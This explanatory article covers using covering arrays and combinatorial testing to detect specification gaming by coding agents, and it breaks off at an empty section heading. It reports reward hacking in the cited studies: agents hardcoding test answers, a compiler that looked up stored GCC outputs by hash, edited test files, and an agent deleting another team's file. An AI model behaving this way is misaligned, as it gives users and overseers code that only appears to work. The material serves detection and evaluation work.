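# Using combinatorial interaction testing to expose specification gaming by coding agents

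## Specification gaming and covering arrays: the background

Combinatorial interaction testing produces a short list of software tests in which every combination of settings up to a chosen size, such as every pair or triple, occurs at least once. Testers developed it for ordinary software, where trying every combination of all the settings would take too long. Specification gaming occurs when an AI system writes a program that passes its tests but does not do what its specification requires. Combinatorial interaction testing may help with this problem because a gamed program usually fails on inputs that its tests left out, and the method provides a systematic way to choose which inputs to try.

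### Working against a test suite

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. A user gives it a written task, called the specification, and often a test suite. Each test runs the software on one input and compares the result with the correct one. The agent writes a first version and runs the suite, then uses the failures to revise the code and reruns the suite until every test passes or the budget runs out. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, where passing the tests can earn the reward, so training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the pass rate.

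A test suite's pass rate is a proxy for how well a program meets its specification. The specification covers every input the program might receive, while the suite contains perhaps a few hundred. When a programmer works from the specification and runs the tests afterwards, the results fairly indicate how the program will behave on other inputs. They become less reliable once someone repeatedly revises the program against the same tests, because many programs can pass a given suite and only some of them behave correctly on inputs outside it.

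Specification gaming means satisfying the check (here, the tests) without doing what the specification asks. Most of the research literature calls it reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Two common forms appear in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built to make cheating easy. An agent can edit the test files, or it can write the expected answers for the test cases directly into the program. Edited test files are easy to detect by comparing them with the originals, but stored answers leave the tests intact, and detecting them from the program's behaviour requires running it on inputs that aren't in the tests.

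In an invented example, the specification for a postage calculator sets a price of 4 for a light parcel and 7 for a heavy one, doubles the price for delivery abroad, and then adds 5 for express service. The agent can run four tests.

| Weight | Destination | Service | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | home | standard | 4 |
| heavy | home | standard | 7 |
| light | abroad | standard | 8 |
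| light | home | express | 9 |

The following program passes all four.

```python
def postage(weight, destination, service):
    stored = {
        ("light", "home", "standard"): 4,
        ("heavy", "home", "standard"): 7,
        ("light", "abroad", "standard"): 8,
        ("light", "home", "express"): 9,
    }
    return stored.get((weight, destination, service), 4)
```

This is a lookup-table solution, which returns stored answers and contains no rule about postage. A heavy parcel going abroad by express should cost 2 × 7 + 5 = 19, but the program returns 4. A second program also passes all four tests and looks much more like a legitimate solution.

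```python
def postage(weight, destination, service):
    base = 7 if weight == "heavy" else 4
    if destination == "abroad":
        return 2 * base
    if service == "express":
        return base + 5
    return base
```

Here every rule in the specification has its own line of code, and each works on its own. But express parcels going abroad are charged the standard rate, because the function returns before it reaches the express charge. An agent that stopped working once the tests passed or a tired human programmer could have written this code.

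### How often agents cheat

Current cheating rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched on December 1, 2026. One of its benchmarks covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two Google models released the same month had higher rates, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

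The spread across the whole list is wider still. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but sampling noise can't explain a difference as large as that between 4% and 60%.

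According to Faisal, the benchmark counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which has little to do with passing tests. Because the tracker's rates cover more than specification gaming in code, the share of Astra's programs that pass their tests but fail their specification could be higher or lower than the tracker's 0.8%.

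The rate also varies widely with circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A model's low cheating rate in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about its behavior in another, which is a reason to check the software itself as well as the model's record.

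### Visible tests, held-out tests and the gap between them

Visible tests are the tests an agent can run while it works; the benchmark SpecBench calls them validation tests. Held-out tests check the same specification, and the agent never sees them. The held-out gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\text{held-out gap} = \frac{\text{visible tests passed}}{\text{all visible tests}} - \frac{\text{held-out tests passed}}{\text{all held-out tests}}$$

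An agent that implemented the specification properly should do about equally well on the visible and held-out tests, so the gap should be near zero. A program fitted to the visible tests scores high on those and lower on the held-out tests. The formula is weak because the held-out score depends on which tests someone chose to hold out. If the held-out tests for the postage calculator were the same four parcels in a different order, both faulty programs would have a gap of zero.

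Some evidence suggests that held-out tests add little. Gabor and colleagues used three detectors on coding-contest problems from LiveCodeBench: held-out unit tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests brought only minimal improvement. This is a real objection to the approach, but probably a limited one. Contest problems are short, and a table of stored answers is easy to spot in a short program. The second postage program contains no such table, and its kind of fault is much harder to find by reading when the software has hundreds of files. Efroni considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable.

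The postage calculator accepts eight inputs, four of them unseen, so a tester could hold out all four. Real software accepts more inputs than anyone can run, so the tester has to choose which ones to hold out.

### Factors, values and interactions

A factor is one thing that can vary in a test, and its values are the settings it can take. For example, the weight of a parcel can be a factor with the values light and heavy. Each test uses one value for every factor. Factors are also called parameters or components, and values are also called levels.

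A t-way interaction is a particular combination of values of t different factors. "Abroad and express" is a two-way interaction, and "heavy, abroad and express" is a three-way interaction. The US standards agency NIST distributes a widely used tool for this kind of testing. NIST's example of a two-way fault is a program that fails when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2" but not when only one of those conditions holds.

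With k factors of v values each, there are $\binom{k}{t}$ ways to pick t factors and $v^t$ ways to set them, so the number of t-way interactions is $\binom{k}{t}v^t$. Five two-valued factors, for example, have 10 × 4 = 40 two-way interactions. A single test on five factors contains ten of these, one for each pair of factors, so the method can cover every interaction with fewer tests than there are interactions.

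*Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues, 2009) introduces combinatorial testing with the example of an application that has to run on Windows or Linux, on Intel or AMD processors, and over IPv4 or IPv6. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, but four are enough to cover every pair of values for any two of the three parameters.

| Test | Processor | Operating system | Protocol |
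|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel | Windows | IPv4 |
| 2 | AMD | Windows | IPv6 |
| 3 | Intel | Linux | IPv6 |
| 4 | AMD | Linux | IPv4 |

Three factors form three pairs, and each pair of factors has four combinations of values, so there are twelve interactions to find.

| Pair of factors | Combination | Test |
|---|---|---|
| System and processor | Windows, Intel | 1 |
| | Windows, AMD | 2 |
| | Linux, Intel | 3 |
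| | Linux, AMD | 4 |
| System and protocol | Windows, IPv4 | 1 |
| | Windows, IPv6 | 2 |
| | Linux, IPv6 | 3 |
| | Linux, IPv4 | 4 |
| Processor and protocol | Intel, IPv4 | 1 |
| | AMD, IPv6 | 2 |
| | Intel, IPv6 | 3 |
| | AMD, IPv4 | 4 |

The table's four tests cover all twelve pairs of values. No smaller set could, because any two factors have four combinations and each test covers only one of them. The tests miss half of the eight triples, such as Windows with Intel and IPv6.

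Going from eight tests to four is a small reduction, but the reduction grows quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues describe a manufacturing system with 20 controls of ten settings each. It has $10^{20}$ configurations, but 180 well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings. For ten two-valued factors, 13 tests cover every triple of settings, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

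### The formal definition, and where it came from

A table with this property is a covering array, and its strength is the size of the interactions it covers. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) uses the notation CA(N; t, k, v) for a covering array with N rows, k columns and entries from a set of v symbols. For any t columns and any of the $v^t$ ways to fill t cells with symbols, at least one row has those symbols in those columns. Rows are tests, columns are factors and symbols are values. The four-row table above is a CA(4; 2, 3, 2). Factors in real software seldom all have the same number of values, so a mixed covering array allows each column its own number of values.

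Covering arrays grew out of orthogonal arrays, which statisticians such as C. R. Rao developed in the 1940s for planning experiments. An orthogonal array must contain every t-way interaction equally often. This balance helps an experimenter estimate the size of each effect, but it can require extra rows. The four-row table is orthogonal because every pair appears exactly once. For pairs of two-valued factors, the number of rows in an orthogonal array must be a multiple of four, and four rows can hold only three factors, so adding a fourth factor requires eight rows. A software tester doesn't need the balance, because seeing a failure once is enough. A covering array only requires every interaction to appear at least once, so five rows are enough for the four factors.

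The five comes from a theorem that Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved in 1973. For pairs of two-valued factors, the minimum number of rows is the smallest N for which

$$k \le \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

With N = 4 the right-hand side is 3, with N = 5 it is 4, and with N = 7 it is 15. Seven tests can therefore cover every pair of settings among fifteen on-off options, which have 32,768 possible configurations. For larger strengths and more values per option, testers rely mostly on search programs. Two influential programs from the 1990s are AETG, which builds an array one row at a time, and IPO, which extends it one column at a time.

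According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover $k$ factors of $v$ values each at strength $t$ grows in proportion to $v^t \log k$. Adding factors therefore enlarges the suite slowly, while each step up in strength multiplies its size by roughly $v$. For 20 factors of three values each, Sarkar and Colbourn cite a bound under which 8,117 rows are enough at strength five. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.5 billion possible configurations, but each of those tests still needs a correct answer to compare against.

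### What the array guarantees

If a program fails whenever a particular combination of t or fewer modelled values is present, a covering array of strength t will expose the failure, provided the tester knows the expected result of every test.

To prove this, suppose first that the combination involves exactly t factors. Some row contains it by definition, and the program fails on that row. If the combination involves fewer factors, we can add others with arbitrary values until there are t, and some row contains this larger combination and therefore the original. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023) state the contrapositive in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*: if every test in the array gives the desired response, any undesired behaviour left in the system results from more than t components. They also point out that a failing row contains many interactions, and the array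 alone does not identify the one responsible.

The argument does not depend on how often the combination occurs in use. Kuhn and colleagues begin with a familiar problem in large applications, where components that ran without trouble for months start to fail when usage jumps, because some new customer's record holds an unusual combination of values that had not come up before. Tests with typical inputs tend to miss such combinations, and random inputs catch more of them but not all. In the manufacturing example, one random test contains any given pair of settings with probability 1/100, so 180 random tests miss that pair with probability $0.99^{180}$, or about 16%. They would therefore miss roughly 3,100 of the system's 19,000 pairs, while the 180 tests in the covering array include every pair.

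Each condition in the guarantee matters, though. "Modelled" restricts it to the factors and values that somebody wrote down. If the postage calculator goes wrong only for parcels of exactly 5 kg, and the model lists only light and heavy, the array is not guaranteed to catch the error. "Whenever" rules out failures that some further value suppresses. For example, a bug in express parcels abroad that vanishes for light ones is a three-way fault, and a strength-two array may miss it. And without the expected result, a test can't detect that a price is wrong.

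Relabeling the four-row table gives a hidden test suite for the postage calculator. The right-hand columns show what the two faulty programs return.

| Weight | Destination | Service | Correct price | Lookup table | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | home | standard | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| light | abroad | express | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| heavy | home | express | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| heavy | abroad | standard | 14 | 4 | 14 |

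Both programs pass every visible test. The lookup table passes one of the four hidden tests, a held-out gap of 75 percentage points, and the second program passes three, a gap of 25 points. A genuine implementation passes all four and has no gap. The array was hardly needed to catch the lookup table, since any parcel outside the visible tests would have exposed it. It was more useful for the second program, whose fault appears only when two particular values occur together. Neither suite includes a heavy express parcel going abroad, so a program that failed only on those parcels would pass all eight tests.

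How far this carries over to real software depends on how many values must combine to make a gamed program fail. In the ordinary software for which NIST has collected failure data, one or two values are usually enough, and no failure has needed more than six, but that software was not written by agents trying to pass a visible test suite. Can covering arrays of a practical size supply hidden tests that a genuine implementation passes and a gamed one fails?

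## What composed hidden tests have found in agent-written software

The closest evidence on this question comes from hidden tests that people composed by hand, without covering arrays. A composed test uses several specified features at once, for example by sending an express parcel abroad. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of systems software, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. They then measured how far each program's score fell when the tests combined features.

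### Visible features, hidden combinations

For each task, the agent receives a specification, starter code with empty functions, and a visible test suite in which each test exercises one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check four parts of an SQL query: SELECT, which picks columns; JOIN, which matches rows from two tables; GROUP BY, which groups rows; and HAVING, which filters the groups. A held-out test can use all four in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

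Each task also comes with a reference implementation, a finished program that passes every test in both suites. These programs range from about 1,500 to about 110,000 lines of code. The specification states that users will combine features, and Zhao and colleagues say that the held-out tests require nothing beyond what the specification and the visible tests already require. If that is right, a program that meets the specification should have a held-out gap near zero. Zhao and colleagues call this gap the "reward hacking gap" and read any positive value as a sign of gaming.

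The experiments used three coding tools. Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode ran models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families. An outer program called the tool repeatedly, ran the visible tests after each call, and decided which version of the code to work on next. It followed one of three search strategies:

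- Linear keeps improving a single version and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also works along a single chain, but it keeps whichever version has scored best on the visible tests.
- AIDE grows a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising one and has the agent write a new draft, fix a bug or make an improvement.

Zhao and colleagues report 2,046 runs, although their counts for the three tools (596, 516 and 800) add up to 1,912. The runs cost about $39,000. All of these models have successors, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date even if the pattern still holds.

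### How large the gaps were

Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores barely separated strong models from weak ones. Held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had almost the same visible score under all three search strategies, and its held-out score was 43 to 48 points lower than its visible score under each one.

Gaps tended to be larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured task size by the length of the reference implementation and found that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

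Their explanation is that the number of possible feature interactions grows much faster than the number of features, so tests of single features leave more and more interactions unchecked. A simpler possible cause is that larger programs have far fewer visible tests per line, which might be enough on its own to widen the gaps. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, even though the reference code for the larger tasks is about nine times as long.

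Task size also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The roughly 2,000 runs cover just 30 tasks, so a few unusual large tasks could be responsible for much of the slope.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps on average, though even the highest-scoring model still had a gap. The comparison includes only about eight models. Codex and Claude Code each ran a single model, so some of the apparent difference between models may come from the tools that ran them.

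A different kind of cheating seems to get worse as models improve. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. In 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The two findings are compatible because a better model is more able both to make features work together and to find a shortcut if the set-up leaves one open.

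### Longer search

In SpecBench, gaps generally didn't shrink when agents had more time to turn a brittle first version into a coherent program. Zhao and colleagues tracked the average gap of the middle half of runs, which a few extreme runs can't distort, and it stayed above zero throughout the search. It rose in the later steps under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th percentile of the gap often rose as well.

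No search strategy was best for every tool. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest held-out scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. WecoAI's released code, *SpecBench*, has standard settings of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps, so these searches are fairly short.

The same four researchers had earlier run 100-step searches on smaller problems, in a study that Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one neural network operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of optimization problems such as scheduling and packing. For these, the visible score used a few problem instances and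 the hidden score used the full set.

The researchers counted a result as reward hacking whenever the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. By that rule, 73.8% of KernelBench results and 46.8% of ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the share of tasks whose visible score improved exceeded the share whose hidden score improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

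That rule probably counts some honest work as hacking. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and ordinary variation in timing can hide that gain. Longer searches produce more kernels that are faster in isolation, so this problem could explain part of the growth between step 10 and step 100.

The study also tried asking the model to review its own history for signs of hacking, but this doesn't look like a substitute for hidden tests. On KernelBench, the hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews. It fell to 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, but was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance, so the improvement at 15% may be luck. Reviewing after every new best visible score lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

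### A compiler that stored its answers

The most blatant case in SpecBench comes from the C compiler task. A compiler translates a program, here one written in C, into instructions a processor can run. It normally breaks the program's text into symbols, works out their grammatical structure and generates the instructions from it.

Codex, running under AIDE, skipped all of this. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input by its hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes, and then produced a program that only printed the stored output.

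This table works like the lookup-table version of the postage calculator, on a larger scale. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selects on visible score, so it chose the table. The search would have kept the table even if the agent had stumbled on the trick only once.

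Almost any input outside the visible suite exposes this program, as with the postage table. The hash depends on the exact text, so even a visible test with one extra space would expose it.

### SQL features that did not work together

Agents failed much more often through what Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation, where each feature works alone but the features fail when combined because they share no representation of the data. Their main example is the database task, where agents wrote separate code for SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING. The result passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

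The failing query they describe joins a table of employees to a table of departments, groups the result by a column from the joined data and filters the groups. In SQL it might look like this.

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

A correct database combines the two tables, then passes on a list of every available column, including `departments.name`. In the isolated version, the JOIN code builds the combined rows, but the GROUP BY code doesn't receive the list of new columns, so it can't find `departments.name` and the query fails. Visible tests that only cover GROUP BY on a single table or JOIN without grouping can't reveal the problem.

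Combinatorial testing might be useful for this kind of fault. The query uses four features, but the failure as described needs only two conditions, a join and grouping by a column from the joined table. If a tester had modelled both as factor values, an array of strength two would have included the combination. One example can't show whether most such faults are this simple. Counting the features in each failing test wouldn't show it either, because a failure may need only some of them.

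Zhao and colleagues say that the database agent had fixed whatever the tests flagged and was not deliberately hacking. No visible test checked for the missing connection. They inspected programs by hand and sorted them into four groups: genuine solutions, feature isolation, edge-case gaps (programs that handle ordinary inputs but miss unusual ones) and deliberate exploits. The paper shows the shares in pie charts and gives no percentages in the accompanying text. Deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation than stronger ones.

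Attempts at cheating may be more frequent than finished programs suggest, because finished programs don't show the attempts that failed. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, 15 of 20 audited tasks had at least one run in which an agent attempted an exploit, but no exploit earned any reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest runs on the same task, which may explain why agents tried them.

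### Showing the agent composed tests

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test contains them, adding such tests might help. Zhao and colleagues tried this with three versions of the visible suite. The first had only the usual single-feature tests, the second added tests that combined features, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. The held-out suite stayed the same.

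The effect of adding composed tests varied by task. They reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, increased it by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed it on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when the agent can build the combination but has not been prompted to. When the combination is difficult, more tests can widen the gap. A compiler's parts depend closely on one another, so a repair that satisfies one new test can break code that another test checks.

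That is plausible, but the gap is an awkward measure here because the visible suite changes between versions. Suppose a database program passes all 15 single-feature tests and 7 of the 11 held-out tests, a gap of 36 points. Someone then adds 15 composed tests to the visible suite, and the unchanged program passes 10 of them. Its visible score drops to 25 out of 30, or 83%, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. If the published gaps use the enlarged suites, some of the database improvement could come from this effect. The held-out pass rate would be a better measure because it uses the same tests each time.

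The held-out test suite is also small. Each of its 11 tests is worth about 9 points, so a fall from 35 to 9 points amounts to about three tests. A single program can't score 35% on 11 tests, since three passes make 27% and four make 36%, so the score in the database case is presumably an average or a loose rounding. The gap in that case was 65 points, but the experiment started from a gap of 35 points on the same task with the same kind of visible tests. Such a large difference between the two baselines suggests that results on this task vary a lot from run to run.

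The experiment still supports showing a coding agent some composed tests, because they can reveal a missing connection that the agent is able to build. But once a combination is visible, the agent can work on it specifically, and passing it becomes weaker evidence about other combinations. The hidden suite therefore has to contain combinations that the visible one lacks. Zhao and colleagues matched their third suite to the held-out tests by difficulty and didn't report how many combinations the two shared, so readers can't tell whether the database agent learned to combine features in general or only learned the combinations it saw.

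### What the held-out scores mix together

The C compiler task has 299 held-out tests, but Zhao and colleagues describe only 88 of them as combinations of features. Another 150 come from the GCC torture suite, a collection of difficult C programs for checking compilers. The remaining 61 contain invalid programs that a compiler should reject. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never reported an error would fail those 61 tests and lose about 20 percentage points, even though it had no trouble combining features. Similarly, missing error checks caused almost the whole gap for Claude's C Compiler, a separate project in which a person supervised the agent.

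A gap of zero can also be misleading. On the compiler task, the gaps of AIDE runs ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55, and the zeros came from compilers that did not work. A program that fails every visible and held-out test has a gap of zero, so the gap can only be interpreted alongside the two scores.

The hidden tests may also be unfair. The reference implementations prove that one program can pass both suites, but not that the specification requires everything the tests check, since whoever wrote the tests may have had the reference program's particular choices in mind. Other benchmarks have had this problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that enforce details the task never states, and they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests on flagged tasks,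 61% of 2,186 rejected solutions passed. SpecBench's specifications were written with the held-out tests in mind, which should reduce the problem, but a similar audit of SpecBench would be useful.

Hidden tests can also miss gaming. Gabor and colleagues found that agents often mix general code with gaming and so pass many held-out tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to deliver a library, a body of code for other programs to use. With the tests available while they worked, they wrote the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Tests that check only the demo's behaviour can't show which code produces it, whatever combinations of features they cover. The tester has to run them through the library itself.

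### Newer models

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, is the closest thing to a repeat of SpecBench with current models. It ran each of 14 models eight times on each of 26 tasks, such as speeding up database engines and designing an electric aircraft. Agents could test their work on some provided cases but were scored on hidden cases that an engineer would expect from the task description.

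On the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where both scores exist, the models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for every model except Gemini 4 Argon, whose gap was 35. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the agents guessed 21 points too high on average. The problem therefore persists in models newer than those in SpecBench, although the two benchmarks' numbers aren't directly comparable because OWE-Bench uses continuous measures such as speed and cost instead of counting passed tests.

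Deliberate cheating explains very little of this gap. Cole and colleagues gave a score of zero to any run in which an intentional exploit reached the submitted work, which changed the scores of only eight of 2,912 runs. This fits the SpecBench finding that most of the shortfall comes from programs that look finished but aren't. The gap may also have less to do with gaming because some of OWE-Bench's hidden cases deliberately differ from the provided ones, and a solution can fall short under new conditions even if the agent used its tests properly.

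### Unknown coverage

No published study appears to have used a covering array to look for specification gaming. Recent research on combinatorial testing has had other aims. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), for example, evaluates ways of measuring the quality of combinatorial test suites. SpecBench comes closest, but its composed tests follow its authors' sense of realistic use, and nobody has published which pairs or triples of features they cover. A large gap is still good evidence that something is wrong, but a small one is harder to interpret because the tests may have left out the combinations on which the program fails.

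Suppose a database has ten optional query features, and each of 11 held-out tests uses three of them. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each test covers three pairs, so the whole suite covers at most 33. At least 12 pairs go untested, no matter how carefully the tests are chosen.

A covering array does better with fewer tests because every row sets all ten features on or off. Six rows are enough to cover every pair of settings, by the theorem of Katona and of Kleitman and Spencer. In one such array, five of the queries use six features each and the sixth uses none. But some features depend on others. HAVING normally needs a GROUP BY to filter, and a query that groups by a joined column has to contain a join, so some rows may describe queries that can't be written.

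## Describing the specification as factors, values and constraints

A program that generates covering arrays processes lists of symbols without interpreting them, so someone first has to supply the factors, the values of each factor and the combinations that can't occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* defines an input parameter model as these three parts. An omission from the model affects every test generated from it.

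### From the text to a model

Park (2026) describes a standard procedure in *Input Space Modeling*, a lecture at Korea University. The tester first lists everything that the specification allows to vary, including the program's surroundings. Park's example is `grep`, a Unix command that searches a file for lines matching a pattern. The user supplies a pattern and a file name, but the result also depends on the file's contents. A single argument can vary in several ways, so Park splits the pattern into four factors: its length, the quotation marks around it, the spaces inside it and the quotation marks inside it. For inputs with a complicated structure, Borazjany, Ghandehari and colleagues (2013) recommend working out the structure before choosing factors and values, in *An Input Space Modeling Methodology for Combinatorial Testing*.

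The tester then divides each factor's possible inputs into classes that the program should handle the same way, and picks a value from each class. If a password must have 6 to 20 characters, the classes are too short, acceptable and too long. Programmers often get the edges of a class wrong, so it helps to pick values on both sides of each edge, here 5, 6, 20 and 21. A program that wrongly rejects passwords of exactly 20 characters would pass tests at lengths 3, 13 and 40.

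The next step is to list the forbidden combinations of values. In `grep`, for example, a pattern without quotation marks can't contain a space, because the command line would treat it as two arguments.

Finally, the tester goes through the specification sentence by sentence and looks for a factor value to exercise each requirement. A requirement without one points to a gap in the model. A value that no sentence supports is also a problem, because a test using it may enforce something the specification doesn't require.

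### A model for a SQL engine

The rest of this reference uses a small SQL query engine as its example. The engine's test database has an `employees` table with the columns `emp_name`, `city`, `salary` and `dept_id`, and a `departments` table with the columns `id` and `dept_name`. The model has eight factors with three values each, and the first value of each factor is the plain default.

| Factor | Default | Second value | Third value |
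|---|---|---|---|
| Join | none | inner | left outer |
| Filter | none | one comparison | two comparisons joined by OR |
| Grouping | none | by one column | by two columns |
| Ordering | none | ascending | descending |
| Column naming | plain | prefixed with the table name | renamed with AS |
| Row limit | none | first 3 rows | 3 rows after skipping 1 |
| NULLs in the data | none | in `salary` | in `dept_id` |
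| Subquery | none | in place of a table | in the list of columns |

An inner join keeps only employees with a matching department, while a left outer join keeps all employees. NULL marks a missing value. A subquery is a query inside another query. Like the file contents in the `grep` example, the NULL factor describes the data rather than the query.

These are two possible rows of the array.

| Factor | Row A | Row B |
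|---|---|---|
| Join | inner | left outer |
| Filter | one comparison | two comparisons joined by OR |
| Grouping | by one column | none |
| Ordering | descending | ascending |
| Column naming | renamed with AS | prefixed with the table name |
| Row limit | first 3 rows | none |
| NULLs in the data | in `dept_id` | in `salary` |
| Subquery | none | in place of a table |

Row A becomes this query, which the test runs on a copy of the data where some employees have no department.

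```sql
SELECT dept_name AS label, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON dept_id = id
WHERE salary > 3000
GROUP BY dept_name
ORDER BY label DESC
LIMIT 3;
```

Row B becomes a query on data where some salaries are missing.

```sql
SELECT departments.dept_name, employees.emp_name
FROM (SELECT * FROM employees) AS employees
LEFT JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
WHERE employees.salary > 3000 OR employees.city = 'Oslo'
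ORDER BY departments.dept_name ASC;
```

The model doesn't determine these queries completely. "Grouping by one column" doesn't specify which column, so the tester needs a rule. Here the tester uses the department's name as both the first output column and the first grouping column if the query has a join, and the employee's city otherwise.

That rule can determine whether the tests expose a fault. The database in SpecBench failed when a query grouped by a column from the joined table. If the tester always grouped by `city`, the array would still contain every pairing of a join with grouping, but none of the queries would trigger the fault. The call for papers for the 2026 workshop on combinatorial testing, IWCT (2026), lists translating rows into runnable tests among the field's open problems because it still takes significant effort.

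With this rule, every combination of the 24 values is a legal query. Some queries have more than one correct answer, because a row limit without an ordering lets the engine return any three rows, and the expected result has to allow for all of these answers. The model is also far from complete. It lacks factors for removing duplicate rows, for data types and for much else in a full SQL specification.

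### Adding HAVING

Suppose that this engine's specification forbids HAVING without GROUP BY, which standard SQL allows by treating all the rows as one group. The model then gains a ninth factor, HAVING, with the values absent and present, and a constraint that HAVING can't be present when grouping is "none". The constraint removes one of the six combinations of HAVING and grouping values, along with every complete query that contains it, which is a sixth of all the queries in the enlarged model.

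If the tester leaves the constraint out, at least one row of a strength-two array has HAVING without grouping. A correct engine rejects that query, so it fails the test if the test expects a table of results. The held-out gap then rises for a reason unrelated to gaming.

Deleting the bad row afterwards can leave legitimate pairs untested. A row with nine factors contains 36 pairs, only one of which is forbidden, and any of the other 35 that appear nowhere else in the array would be lost. The generator therefore needs the constraint from the start, so that it can place those pairs in legal rows. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, report that testers often handle constraints by altering an array built without them. Most established tools don't require such alterations. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity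 and Reliability*, call support for constraints "an essential feature for real-world testing" and provide it in ACTS, the generator that NIST distributes.

Constraints can also imply others that nobody wrote down. Suppose a tenth factor records whether the HAVING condition contains the word NOT. NOT requires HAVING, and HAVING requires grouping, so NOT without grouping is impossible. A generator has to derive these implied constraints, or it will search for a row that can't exist.

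Serra and colleagues also show that for two on-off factors, forbidding two of the four combinations always makes one factor redundant. Either that factor can take only one value, or the other factor determines it. A modeller who finds two forbidden combinations for the same pair can usually simplify the model.

Constraints mainly make the mathematics harder. The formula for covering pairs of on-off factors no longer applies once some pairs are forbidden. Finding the smallest array then becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Testers can accept an array a few rows longer than necessary.

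### Inputs that the program should reject

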